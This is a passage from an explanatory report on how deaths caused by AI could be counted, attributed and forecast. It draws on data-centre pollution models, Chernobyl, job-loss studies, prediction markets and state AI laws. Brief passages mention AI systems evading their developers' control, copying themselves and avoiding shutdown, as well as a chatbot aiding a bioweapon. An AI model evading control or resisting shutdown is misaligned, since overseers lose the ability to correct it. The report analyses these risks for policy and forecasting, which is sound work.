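If 10% of such patients die with prompt treatment and 15% die when an AI error delays it, the excess share of deaths after a delay is (15 − 10) ÷ 15, or one-third. Of 300 patients who died after such errors, about 100 would have survived with prompt treatment, but nobody could tell which 100. A court that asked whether the error more likely than not caused a particular death might answer no in all 300 cases. The number of AI-attributable deaths could also exceed 100, because prompt treatment might have postponed some of the other deaths without preventing them.

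Logs are more informative when they show what would have happened otherwise. For example, a hospital could run the old and new versions of the software on the same X-rays and count the cases that only the new one missed. That would show how the update changed the software's readings, though doctors might have overruled either version.

### The calculated deaths from data centres

Some deaths leave no usable evidence in either the totals or the individual records. Researchers can still calculate how many to expect, as they do for air pollution generally. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, did this for data centres in the contiguous United States:

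1. They started with electricity use. Data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, and a government-funded report projected 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, depending on how fast the industry grows.
2. They converted electricity into emissions. If data centres use 10% of the power in a grid region, the method assigns them 10% of the pollution from that region's power stations. Han and colleagues added pollution from diesel backup generators, which they assumed emit 10% of what their permits allow.
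3. They estimated where the pollution goes. COBRA, a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency, has a table of how much emissions in one place raise pollution in each county.
4. They converted pollution into deaths with a concentration-response formula, which relates the death rate to the amount of fine particles in the air.
5. They added up the results for all counties.

The formula in the fourth step works roughly like this:

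Added deaths = deaths in the county × (1 − e^(−β × added particles))

Particle concentration is measured in micrograms per cubic metre, and β measures how strongly it affects the death rate. COBRA has a low β of 0.00639 and a high β of 0.01133. In a hypothetical county with 10,000 deaths a year, an extra 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre would cause about 6 deaths a year with the low value and 11 with the high one. The low value is close to the 6% increase in the death rate per 10 micrograms that the British committee used in its estimate for 2008, and the high value corresponds to an increase of about 12%.

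| Year and scenario | Electricity use | Calculated deaths | Low and high estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 TWh | 433 | 320–546 |
| 2028, low growth | 325 TWh | 705 | 529–880 |
| 2028, high growth | 580 TWh | 1,262 | 947–1,576 |

The high-growth figure, which Han and colleagues round to 1,300, is about 0.04% of the 3.09 million deaths in the United States in 2025. Even with a perfect baseline, an analyst could expect to detect an increase in a year's total only if it were at least about forty times as large.

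These are deaths from all data centres, including those that stream films and process bank payments. Assuming AI accounted for half of their electricity, its share in 2028 would be about 630 deaths.

The low and high estimates differ mostly because they use different formulas, so the real uncertainty is wider. COBRA's emissions forecasts assume the regulations in force in May 2018. The second step assigns data centres an average share of a region's pollution, but new demand may keep open old coal plants that would otherwise have closed, in which case the true toll is higher. The estimate also leaves out chip manufacturing and new gas plants built to supply data centres directly. According to Qiang and colleagues, American developers had 189 gigawatts of such gas capacity in development by mid-2026, almost twice as much as six months earlier.

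Han and colleagues describe their results as modelled estimates for the whole population. They say that the results are not observed health outcomes and cannot be traced to individuals.

Satellites directly measured the nitrogen dioxide from the turbines at Colossus 2, but Qiang and colleagues had to use a model to estimate that they cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year. Using a response formula from a more recent study nearly doubled the estimate, to 8.5. No death register could confirm either figure, because the deaths would be few and about half would occur among millions of people more than 150 kilometres away.

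### Chernobyl and the case for counting

The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident led to a long dispute over the calculated number of deaths. WHO's *Chernobyl* estimates that radiation could eventually kill up to about 4,000 people in the most exposed groups, such as emergency workers and evacuees. A later WHO report, which also covered people in less contaminated areas, raised this to as many as 9,000, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*. WHO's cancer agency, IARC (2018), cites models that predict about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065.

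These estimates differ largely because they cover different populations. Scientific American traced the smallest and most famous estimate to a 2005 UN press release that presented the figure as new, although it came from a 1996 paper by seven scientists.

Even the 4,000 deaths would be difficult to observe. *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes an official estimate that about 100,000 people in the most exposed groups would die of cancer anyway. If we assume that baseline had an error of 3%, the smallest detectable increase would be about 8,400 deaths. IARC concluded that European cancer trends showed no increase that researchers could clearly attribute to the accident, apart from thyroid cancer in the most contaminated regions.

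*Sources, Effects and Risks of Ionizing Radiation*, by the UN radiation committee UNSCEAR, distinguishes attributing observed health effects to past exposure from inferring the risk of an exposure, which researchers can do even when they have observed no effect. The rise in childhood thyroid cancer after Chernobyl is an observed effect attributed to exposure, while most of the 16,000 predicted deaths are inferred.

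UNSCEAR recommended against multiplying very low radiation doses by large populations to estimate deaths. It accepted that health authorities might need such projections to compare risks, provided that they took full account of the uncertainty and treated the projected deaths as notional.

The main reason for caution is that a small error in estimating a tiny risk can add many false deaths when the risk is multiplied across a large population. If a model wrongly assigns a one-in-a-million chance of death to each of a billion people exposed to something at a harmless level, it will predict 1,000 deaths that never happen. Including more people only increases the false toll. Once a newspaper has repeated a calculated number, it can also seem as reliable as a list of named deaths.

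But leaving such deaths out counts them as zero, which may be much further from the truth. It would also favour harms that are spread thinly. A power station that shortened the lives of a thousand people downwind would be counted as less deadly than one that killed ten workers. A government choosing between a gas plant with filters and one without needs some estimate of the difference, and it cannot wait for death records to provide one.

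The data-centre estimate is better supported than the Chernobyl predictions for people with very low doses. Researchers have found higher death rates at the levels of fine particles that Americans already breathe, and data centres add slightly to those levels. Models of low-dose radiation rely much more on studies of people who received higher doses, including atomic bomb survivors. It is therefore reasonable to count pollution deaths from AI, as long as they are listed separately from identified deaths and measured excess deaths, because a total that combined 1,262 calculated deaths with a handful of court cases would mean very little.

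### Deaths that AI prevents

If AI-assisted medicine lowered world deaths by 1% in 2030, it would prevent about 0.7 million deaths, enough to offset the same number of AI-caused deaths in the world total. Deaths by age could still reveal a change if, for example, fewer old people died of heart disease while more young people died in wars.

No evidence so far shows anything close to a 1% reduction. Some of the best evidence comes from hospital warning systems. Kaiser Permanente, an American health company, introduced a program that predicts which patients are about to deteriorate. Nineteen of its hospitals in northern California started using the program at different times between 2016 and 2019, so researchers could compare patients who set off an alert with similar patients at hospitals that didn't have it yet.

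*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) found that the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with Kaiser's program. Kaiser has estimated that the program saves roughly 500 lives a year. The prediction model is simple by today's standards, and specially trained nurses review its alerts, so the benefit is not due to the software alone.

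Randomised trials provide stronger evidence. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) reported a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. In one group, doctors received a warning when AI judged from a patient's heart recording that the risk of death was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group died, compared with 4.3% in the other. That is about 55 fewer deaths among 8,000 patients, but the confidence interval for the relative reduction runs from 1% to 30%, so the true benefit could be very small.

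Many other studies don't measure deaths. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Finding cancers earlier should save some lives, but some of the additional tumours might never have become dangerous. The evidence on driverless cars is similarly limited, and is much stronger for injuries than for deaths.

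Kaiser's program covers a region where the company has about 4.5 million members. At 500 lives saved a year, preventing 1% of world deaths, or about 0.7 million a year, would take roughly 1,400 programs of that size, serving more than six billion people. AI could reach 1% sooner through new drugs or by bringing basic diagnosis to places without doctors, but nobody has yet measured an effect on that scale.

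Researchers can run a trial of an AI tool that they hope will save lives, but they cannot ethically run one of a tool that they expect to kill people. They may therefore have good estimates of the deaths that AI prevents in hospitals but much poorer estimates of the deaths it causes elsewhere. A net effect calculated from the two would be only as reliable as the poorer estimate.

### A pandemic with a disputed origin

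Suppose a pandemic kills 5 million people in 2034, and investigators suspect that someone created the pathogen with help from AI. The excess would be clear in the worldwide death total. To attribute it to AI, the investigators would have to establish that the pathogen came from a person's deliberate or careless work, that this person used AI, and that the pandemic would not have happened without AI.

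Even the origin of a group of deaths can take years to establish. In 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the cause remained in dispute until the 1990s. Matthew Meselson and colleagues then mapped where the victims had been and showed in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory. The direction of the zone matched the wind on a single day in April. The same kind of evidence linked nitrogen dioxide to the turbines at Colossus 2.

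Such a map soon stops showing the source if a virus spreads from person to person. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions about the origin of COVID-19 from much the same evidence. By 2023, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory origin. The CIA, previously undecided, judged in January 2025 that a laboratory origin was more likely, but with low confidence.

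Proof of a laboratory origin would not establish what role AI played. An AI company's logs might show that a suspect had consulted its model, but if the suspect had run a downloadable model on a private computer, there might be no logs. Even a log of the conversation would not prove that the model's help mattered, since an expert might have found the same information elsewhere.

The formula for the missed pneumonia applies here too. If, for illustration, the suspect had a 10% chance of causing a pandemic with AI and a 2% chance without it, the probability that this pandemic would not have happened without AI is (10 − 2) ÷ 10, or 80%. Multiplying this by the 5 million deaths gives an expected 4 million attributable to AI. The true number would be close to either 5 million or zero, depending on whether the pandemic would have happened anyway. Experts who agreed on every fact about the outbreak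 could still disagree about the 2%, and counting deaths could not settle the question.

### Deaths after job loss

If AI puts large numbers of people out of work, some of them may die earlier as a result. Studies of mass layoffs give an idea of how large this effect might be. People who lose their jobs may already be in worse health, but a worker's health is much less likely to be the reason for the job loss when a factory dismisses a large part of its workforce.

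*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, 2009) linked employment records from Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s to death records. Among men who lost long-held jobs in a mass layoff, death rates were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the following year and still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. For a man who lost his job at 40, that would shorten life by 1 to 1.5 years.

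Results from Sweden are similar for men but not for women. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie, 2009) studied workers whose workplaces closed in 1987 or 1988. Despite Sweden's generous welfare system, men's risk of death was 44% higher over the first four years. Women's overall risk did not rise, but suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled for both sexes.

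If AI cost 10 million Americans their jobs in one year, and 3 in every 1,000 of them would ordinarily die in the following year, 30,000 deaths would be expected even if job loss had no effect on mortality. If the Pennsylvania results applied to all 10 million, there would be 15,000 to 30,000 more deaths, still below the 50,000 that an analyst could expect to detect in the national total. But researchers who linked layoff records to death records, as Sullivan and von Wachter did, would easily see the increase, because chance alone would move the 30,000 expected deaths by only about 170.

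The national total might even fall. In *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?*, Christopher Ruhm (2000) found that when unemployment in an American state rose by one percentage point, its death rate fell by about 0.5%. Possible reasons include less traffic and cleaner air. Ruhm later found that this relationship had largely faded, although other economists found it again in the recession that began in 2007. Job losses from AI might not reduce deaths in this way, because the economy, traffic and pollution could keep growing while jobs disappeared.

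Deaths after job loss would also be recorded under ordinary codes. *The effect of economic crisis and austerity measures on deaths of despair* defines deaths of despair in Brazil by combining dozens of ICD-10 codes for suicide, alcohol and drugs. None of these codes shows whether the person had recently lost a job.

Such deaths usually have several causes. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality in the United States* (Venkataramani et al., 2020) compared manufacturing counties near car plants that closed with counties where the plants stayed open. Five years after a closure, deaths from opioid overdoses were 85% higher than expected. Many of the victims might have lived if the plant had stayed open, and many might have lived if opioids had been harder to get. The same death can count toward both causes, so the tolls for separate causes can add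 up to more than the number of people who died.

If the plants had closed because of AI, those deaths would count as AI-attributable under the definition used here. But the reason for a layoff is often unclear. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway because sales were falling, or avoid mentioning AI when it did replace people. Researchers could then measure the deaths after layoffs quite accurately and still not know how many of the layoffs AI had caused.

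## Writing and resolving forecasts about AI-caused deaths

If researchers can't agree on whether AI caused a layoff, they won't agree on whether it caused the deaths that followed. Anyone who forecasts deaths from AI has to address this disagreement in advance, because somebody must eventually decide whether the forecast came true. A usable forecasting question needs a number of deaths, a time period, a description of what AI must have done, and the evidence that will be used to decide the answer.

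### Existing questions and their forecasts

Question 7814 on Metaculus, a website where volunteers publish forecasts, is *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. It covers only AI systems that behave unexpectedly, so an attack with an AI weapon that worked as intended would not count.

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money. Its market *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* uses a definition of harm from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues the dangers of AI. Another Manifold market, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, copies a question by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini about the most harm an AI system will do in any three-day period.

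In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The researcher Rose Hadshar summarised the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

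| Question | Threshold | Deadline | Forecast | Date of forecast | How it resolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus 7814 | 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | End of 2031 | 80% (141 forecasters) | October 2025 | Metaculus decides |
| MIT market on Manifold | 1,000 deaths in one incident or a linked chain | End of 2035 | 73% (6 traders) | About February 2026 | An official report or major news article gives AI as a primary cause |
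| Carlini's question on Manifold | Any number of deaths or dollars within three days | 2027 | 64% for under 100 deaths or $100 million; 5% for at least 100,000 deaths or $100 billion (3 traders) | Undated | Someone judges who was legally or morally at fault |
| Tournament (Hadshar) | Over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, experts 12% | 31 October 2022 | Forecasters earned points for predicting each other's answers |

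The two Manifold forecasts deserve little weight, since a single new trader could move either of them a long way.

The tournament's scoring method lets the organizers award prizes before 2100, but it can't show whether the superforecasters or the experts are closer to the truth. Their records on shorter questions don't help either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

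The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a newer panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1% respectively.

### Deaths or dollars

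Many of these questions accept financial damage instead of deaths, at very different rates of exchange:

| Question | Deaths | Or damage of | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's 2026 panel, smaller disaster | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus, larger disaster | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Metaculus 7814 | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Carlini | 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million |
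| MIT expert survey | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The last row comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A catastrophic outcome could be a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms, so these probabilities are not forecasts of a million deaths.

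Metaculus 7814 has the same problem. A faulty AI system that grounded an airline for a week might cost $1 billion, enough to resolve the question positively, without killing anyone. The 80% forecast is therefore not an 80% chance of 100 deaths.

The institute's 2026 panel suggests that the chance of 100 deaths is much lower. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, and multiplying the two gives about 16%. Any AI-driven event that killed 100 people would also pass the threshold of 50 deaths, so the experts' chance of one by 2031 should be no higher than about 16%.

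The gap between 16% and 80% may mean that Metaculus forecasters expect an expensive malfunction rather than a deadly one. They may also be more pessimistic, and multiplying two medians gives only a rough estimate. Separate questions about deaths and damage would settle the matter.

In October 2025, Metaculus also had a forecast of 40% for the larger disaster, up from 25% in an earlier reading. That question's death threshold is ten times that of question 7814, but its damage threshold is 200 times as high. A forecaster who changed one answer and not the other might therefore be thinking about either deaths or damage.

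### Which thresholds a death total could settle

The world total can resolve only questions about very large tolls. This table assumes that all the deaths occur in 2030, when the UN projects 67.8 million deaths without an AI disaster:

| Deaths caused by AI | Share of 2030 deaths | Would the world total show them? | Would a national total show them? | Evidence that would settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
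| 100 | 0.00015% | No | Only in a tiny country | Inquests, court findings, accident reports |
| 1,000 | 0.0015% | No | Only in a small country | An official inquiry with a list of victims |
| 10,000 | 0.015% | No | In a medium-sized country, but not the United States | Case records, and weekly deaths in the affected area |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | No | In the United States, if all the deaths were there | Death registers or surveys, plus a technical investigation |
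| 1 million | 1.5% | Only just, if they were sudden | Yes, if a few countries had most of them | National estimates of excess deaths, plus evidence of the cause |
| 10 million | 15% | Yes | Yes, in most affected countries | Several estimates of the toll, plus evidence of the cause |
| 10% of humanity (856 million) | 1,260% | Yes | Yes | Evidence of the cause |

The fourth column depends on where the deaths occur. If AI killed 100,000 people, distributed across countries in the same proportions as all other deaths, about 4,600 of them would be Americans, far fewer than the 50,000 that an analyst could expect to detect in the American total.

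A question about a toll of up to 100,000 therefore has to rely on investigators who identify the victims, or on mortality data from the places where the victims died. Forecasters could not resolve a question about 10,000 deaths "according to UN mortality statistics".

Larger tolls are easy to see, but it can still be hard to tell whether they exceed a threshold. Suppose someone had asked in 2020 whether the pandemic would cause 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. The answer would be no by WHO's latest estimate of 14.0 million, but yes by IHME's revised estimate of 15.9 million. The question has to specify which organisation's estimates to use, and which edition.

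### Ten per cent of humanity

The UN projects about 351 million deaths from 2030 to 2034 in a population of about 8.56 billion, so about 4% of humanity will die in those five years even if nothing unusual happens. The threshold of 10% of humanity is 856 million deaths. If background deaths count towards it, 856 − 351 = 505 million excess deaths are enough to reach it.

Forecasters have used at least three versions of the threshold. The 2026 panel's threshold for an AI-related catastrophe is that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by its end. Read literally, this includes people who die of old age. When Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, described its threshold in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he spoke of the chance that a risk would "lead to" the death of at least 10%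 of the population, which excludes background deaths. Hadshar also cites a Metaculus question about an AI failure that reduces the human population by more than 10%. Births matter under that wording because the UN's figures imply that the population would otherwise grow by about 320 million in these five years.

| Wording | Deaths that AI would have to cause, 2030–2034 |
|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die, from any cause | Just over 500 million |
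| AI kills more than 10% of people | About 860 million |
| The population falls by more than 10% | About 1.2 billion |

(The last figure assumes that births continue as projected, which they probably would not.)

The first two wordings differ by about 350 million deaths, many times the toll of COVID-19. This difference may not have affected the forecasts much, since few people can distinguish the chance of 500 million deaths from the chance of 860 million. History is little help with either number because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, it is unclear whether any recorded event has killed a tenth of humanity within five years.

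### Death thresholds in American law

California and New York have both written a threshold number of deaths into law. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

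The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same definition (New York State Senate). The original version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the change on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

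The threshold of 50 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would pass it. A chatbot linked to 60 suicides in different towns probably would not, because those would be separate incidents. Neither law covers lawful federal government activity, so both exclude many military uses.

Developers must also report some much smaller incidents. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person dies or is hurt, that is a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

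Both states exempt these reports from public-records laws. California will publish only anonymised, aggregated information each year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. A forecasting question that depended on the reports would need to be resolvable from these annual summaries.

### Recurring faults

The most basic fault is leaving causation undefined. Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable* covers "agentic human deaths from AI", but the list of deaths and the method of counting were still to be decided. One user asked whether 100 deaths from AI medical errors over several months would count. The market stood at 87%, but that number means very little without an answer to the user's question.

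Even clear definitions can disagree about the same event. Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a pathogen that kills 2,000 people:

- Carlini's question would count no deaths if the judge held the terrorist at fault.
- Metaculus 7814 would probably not count them either, because the chatbot did what the user asked. Someone could argue, though, that the failure of its safeguards was a malfunction.
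- The Californian law would cover the attack if the chatbot ran on a frontier model that gave expert-level help and materially contributed to the deaths.
- The MIT market is hard to call. It includes misuse, but it also requires the AI to be directly involved in the chain of operations.

People who worry about AI acting on its own need different forecasting questions from people who worry about criminals using it. If a question covers both risks, its writer should state that in the text.

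Several questions are also unclear about whether they count a single event or a running total. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which stood at 71% for the end of 2030 in late October 2025, excludes cumulative damage from multiple incidents. But its examples of qualifying incidents include a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves, which would almost certainly happen in many separate conversations. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* has a clear rule: separate incidents count together if they cause a million deaths within 365 days. Its eight traders gave that a 10% chance by 2035.

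The MIT market requires one incident or a clearly linked chain, but its creator later said that deaths from a fleet of driverless cars could accumulate over the years, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. Cars that caused half as many deaths per mile as American drivers would cause 1,000 deaths in about 182 billion miles, roughly 6% of the distance Americans drive in a year. Human drivers would have caused 2,000 deaths over the same distance, so the market could resolve "yes" because of a technology that had saved 1,000 lives.

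Some forecasts have deadlines too early for the evidence to be available. The MIT market requires a report by 31 December 2035 and resolves "no" the next day if nobody has documented a case. A disaster that December would have to be documented within days to count. Official findings and mortality estimates take much longer. WHO, for example, did not publish its figures for 2023 until October 2026.

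Under that rule, the market also resolves to "no" if nobody reports the deaths. If 1,000 people died because of a faulty diagnostic system in a country with few death certificates, for example, there might be no report. This is acceptable when a question asks what investigators will report, as this market's title does with the word "blamed", but it is a mistake to quote the market's probability as the chance that AI will kill 1,000 people.

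### Rewriting a question

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025) has most of these faults. It covers the next ten years but was due to close after one month. Its description is just a link to a news article, with no definition of "cause" or "millions" and no source for the death toll.

A better version would be: "Will a single event that begins between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2035 cause at least 2 million AI-attributable deaths within twelve months of its start?" It would need these rules:

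| Point | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | One attack, accident, epidemic or war, with its direct consequences. Separate events do not add up. |
| Deaths | Deaths that would not have occurred when they did without AI. Background deaths do not count, and nobody subtracts lives that AI saved elsewhere. |
| Role of AI | AI systems acting on their own and people using AI as a tool both count. |
| Death toll | WHO's latest central estimate for the event. If WHO has none, a panel of five experts, named before forecasting opens, chooses the best published estimate or makes its own. |
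| Cause | If the toll is at least 2 million, each panel member estimates the probability that at least 2 million of the deaths were AI-attributable. |
| Resolution | On 31 December 2040, at the panel's median probability, or at 0% if no event reached 2 million deaths. |

The threshold of 2 million is about twice the smallest sudden rise an analyst could expect to detect in the world total. The twelve-month limit excludes slow harms, which could kill as many people without a detectable rise in the total. The twelve months need not match a calendar year, because counting by calendar year would split the toll of a disaster that began in July. The resolution date is four years after the last death that could count.

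Resolving a question at a probability is unusual, but it suits cases where the cause is disputed. In the earlier example of a pandemic that killed 5 million people, the investigators estimated an 80% chance that it would not have happened without AI. If the panel agreed, the question would resolve at 80%, and a forecaster who had said 70% would score better than one who had said 5%. Cancelling the question whenever the cause was uncertain would be simpler, but it would discard the cases that matter most. The panel could still be biased or wrong, so forecasters should know its members in advance.

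A question about a small toll should be limited to identified deaths, as in "How many deaths that occur in 2030 will courts, coroners or official accident investigators attribute to an AI system in findings published by the end of 2033?" If no such findings are published, zero is the correct answer, because the question is about findings. The answer would probably be lower than the true number of AI-attributable deaths.

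### What a normal death total should change

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI added 50,000 deaths, net, in 2030 and an 80% chance that it added none. The world total then turns out to be normal, meaning that it does not set off the two-sided alarm described earlier. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

New probability = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the original probability, a is the chance of a normal total if AI added the deaths, and b is the chance of a normal total if it did not.

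By design, b is 95%. With an ordinary variation of 0.3 million deaths and an assumed baseline error of 2%, a is 94.985%. The new probability is:

(0.20 × 0.94985) ÷ (0.20 × 0.94985 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 19.997%

The forecaster has learned almost nothing, because a normal total was nearly as likely with the 50,000 deaths as without them.

For 5 million deaths, a is about 5%, and the same calculation lowers the probability from 20% to 1.3%. A forecaster who started at a more realistic 1% would end at about 0.05%.

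How far the probability falls depends on the accuracy of the baseline:

| Assumed baseline error | 50,000 deaths: 20% becomes | 5 million deaths: 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.99% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 2% | 20.00% | 1.3% |
| 4% | 20.00% | 13% |

The tiny figure in the first row is too low to take literally. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve exactly, but the chance that the UN's projection is much less accurate than expected is far greater than one in a million. The calculation also covers only the net effect.

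A direct search would be more informative about the smaller toll. Suppose investigators search hospital records and accident reports, and would have a 60% chance of finding the 50,000 deaths if they had occurred. If they find nothing, the probability that the deaths occurred drops from 20% to about 9%. Finding nothing is useful evidence only if the search had a good chance of finding the deaths, so the investigators need to estimate that chance.

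Normal death totals are also weak evidence about disasters that might come later. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and experts put it at 0.35%, so both groups expected to reach 2030 without one. If none happens by then, someone who began with 50% confidence in each group's forecast should raise their confidence in the superforecasters' only to 50.1%.

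In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for better questions. They brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants, whose final median estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% and 20% respectively. One of the best questions found after eight weeks was whether evaluators would discover dangerous abilities in AI systems by 2030, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.
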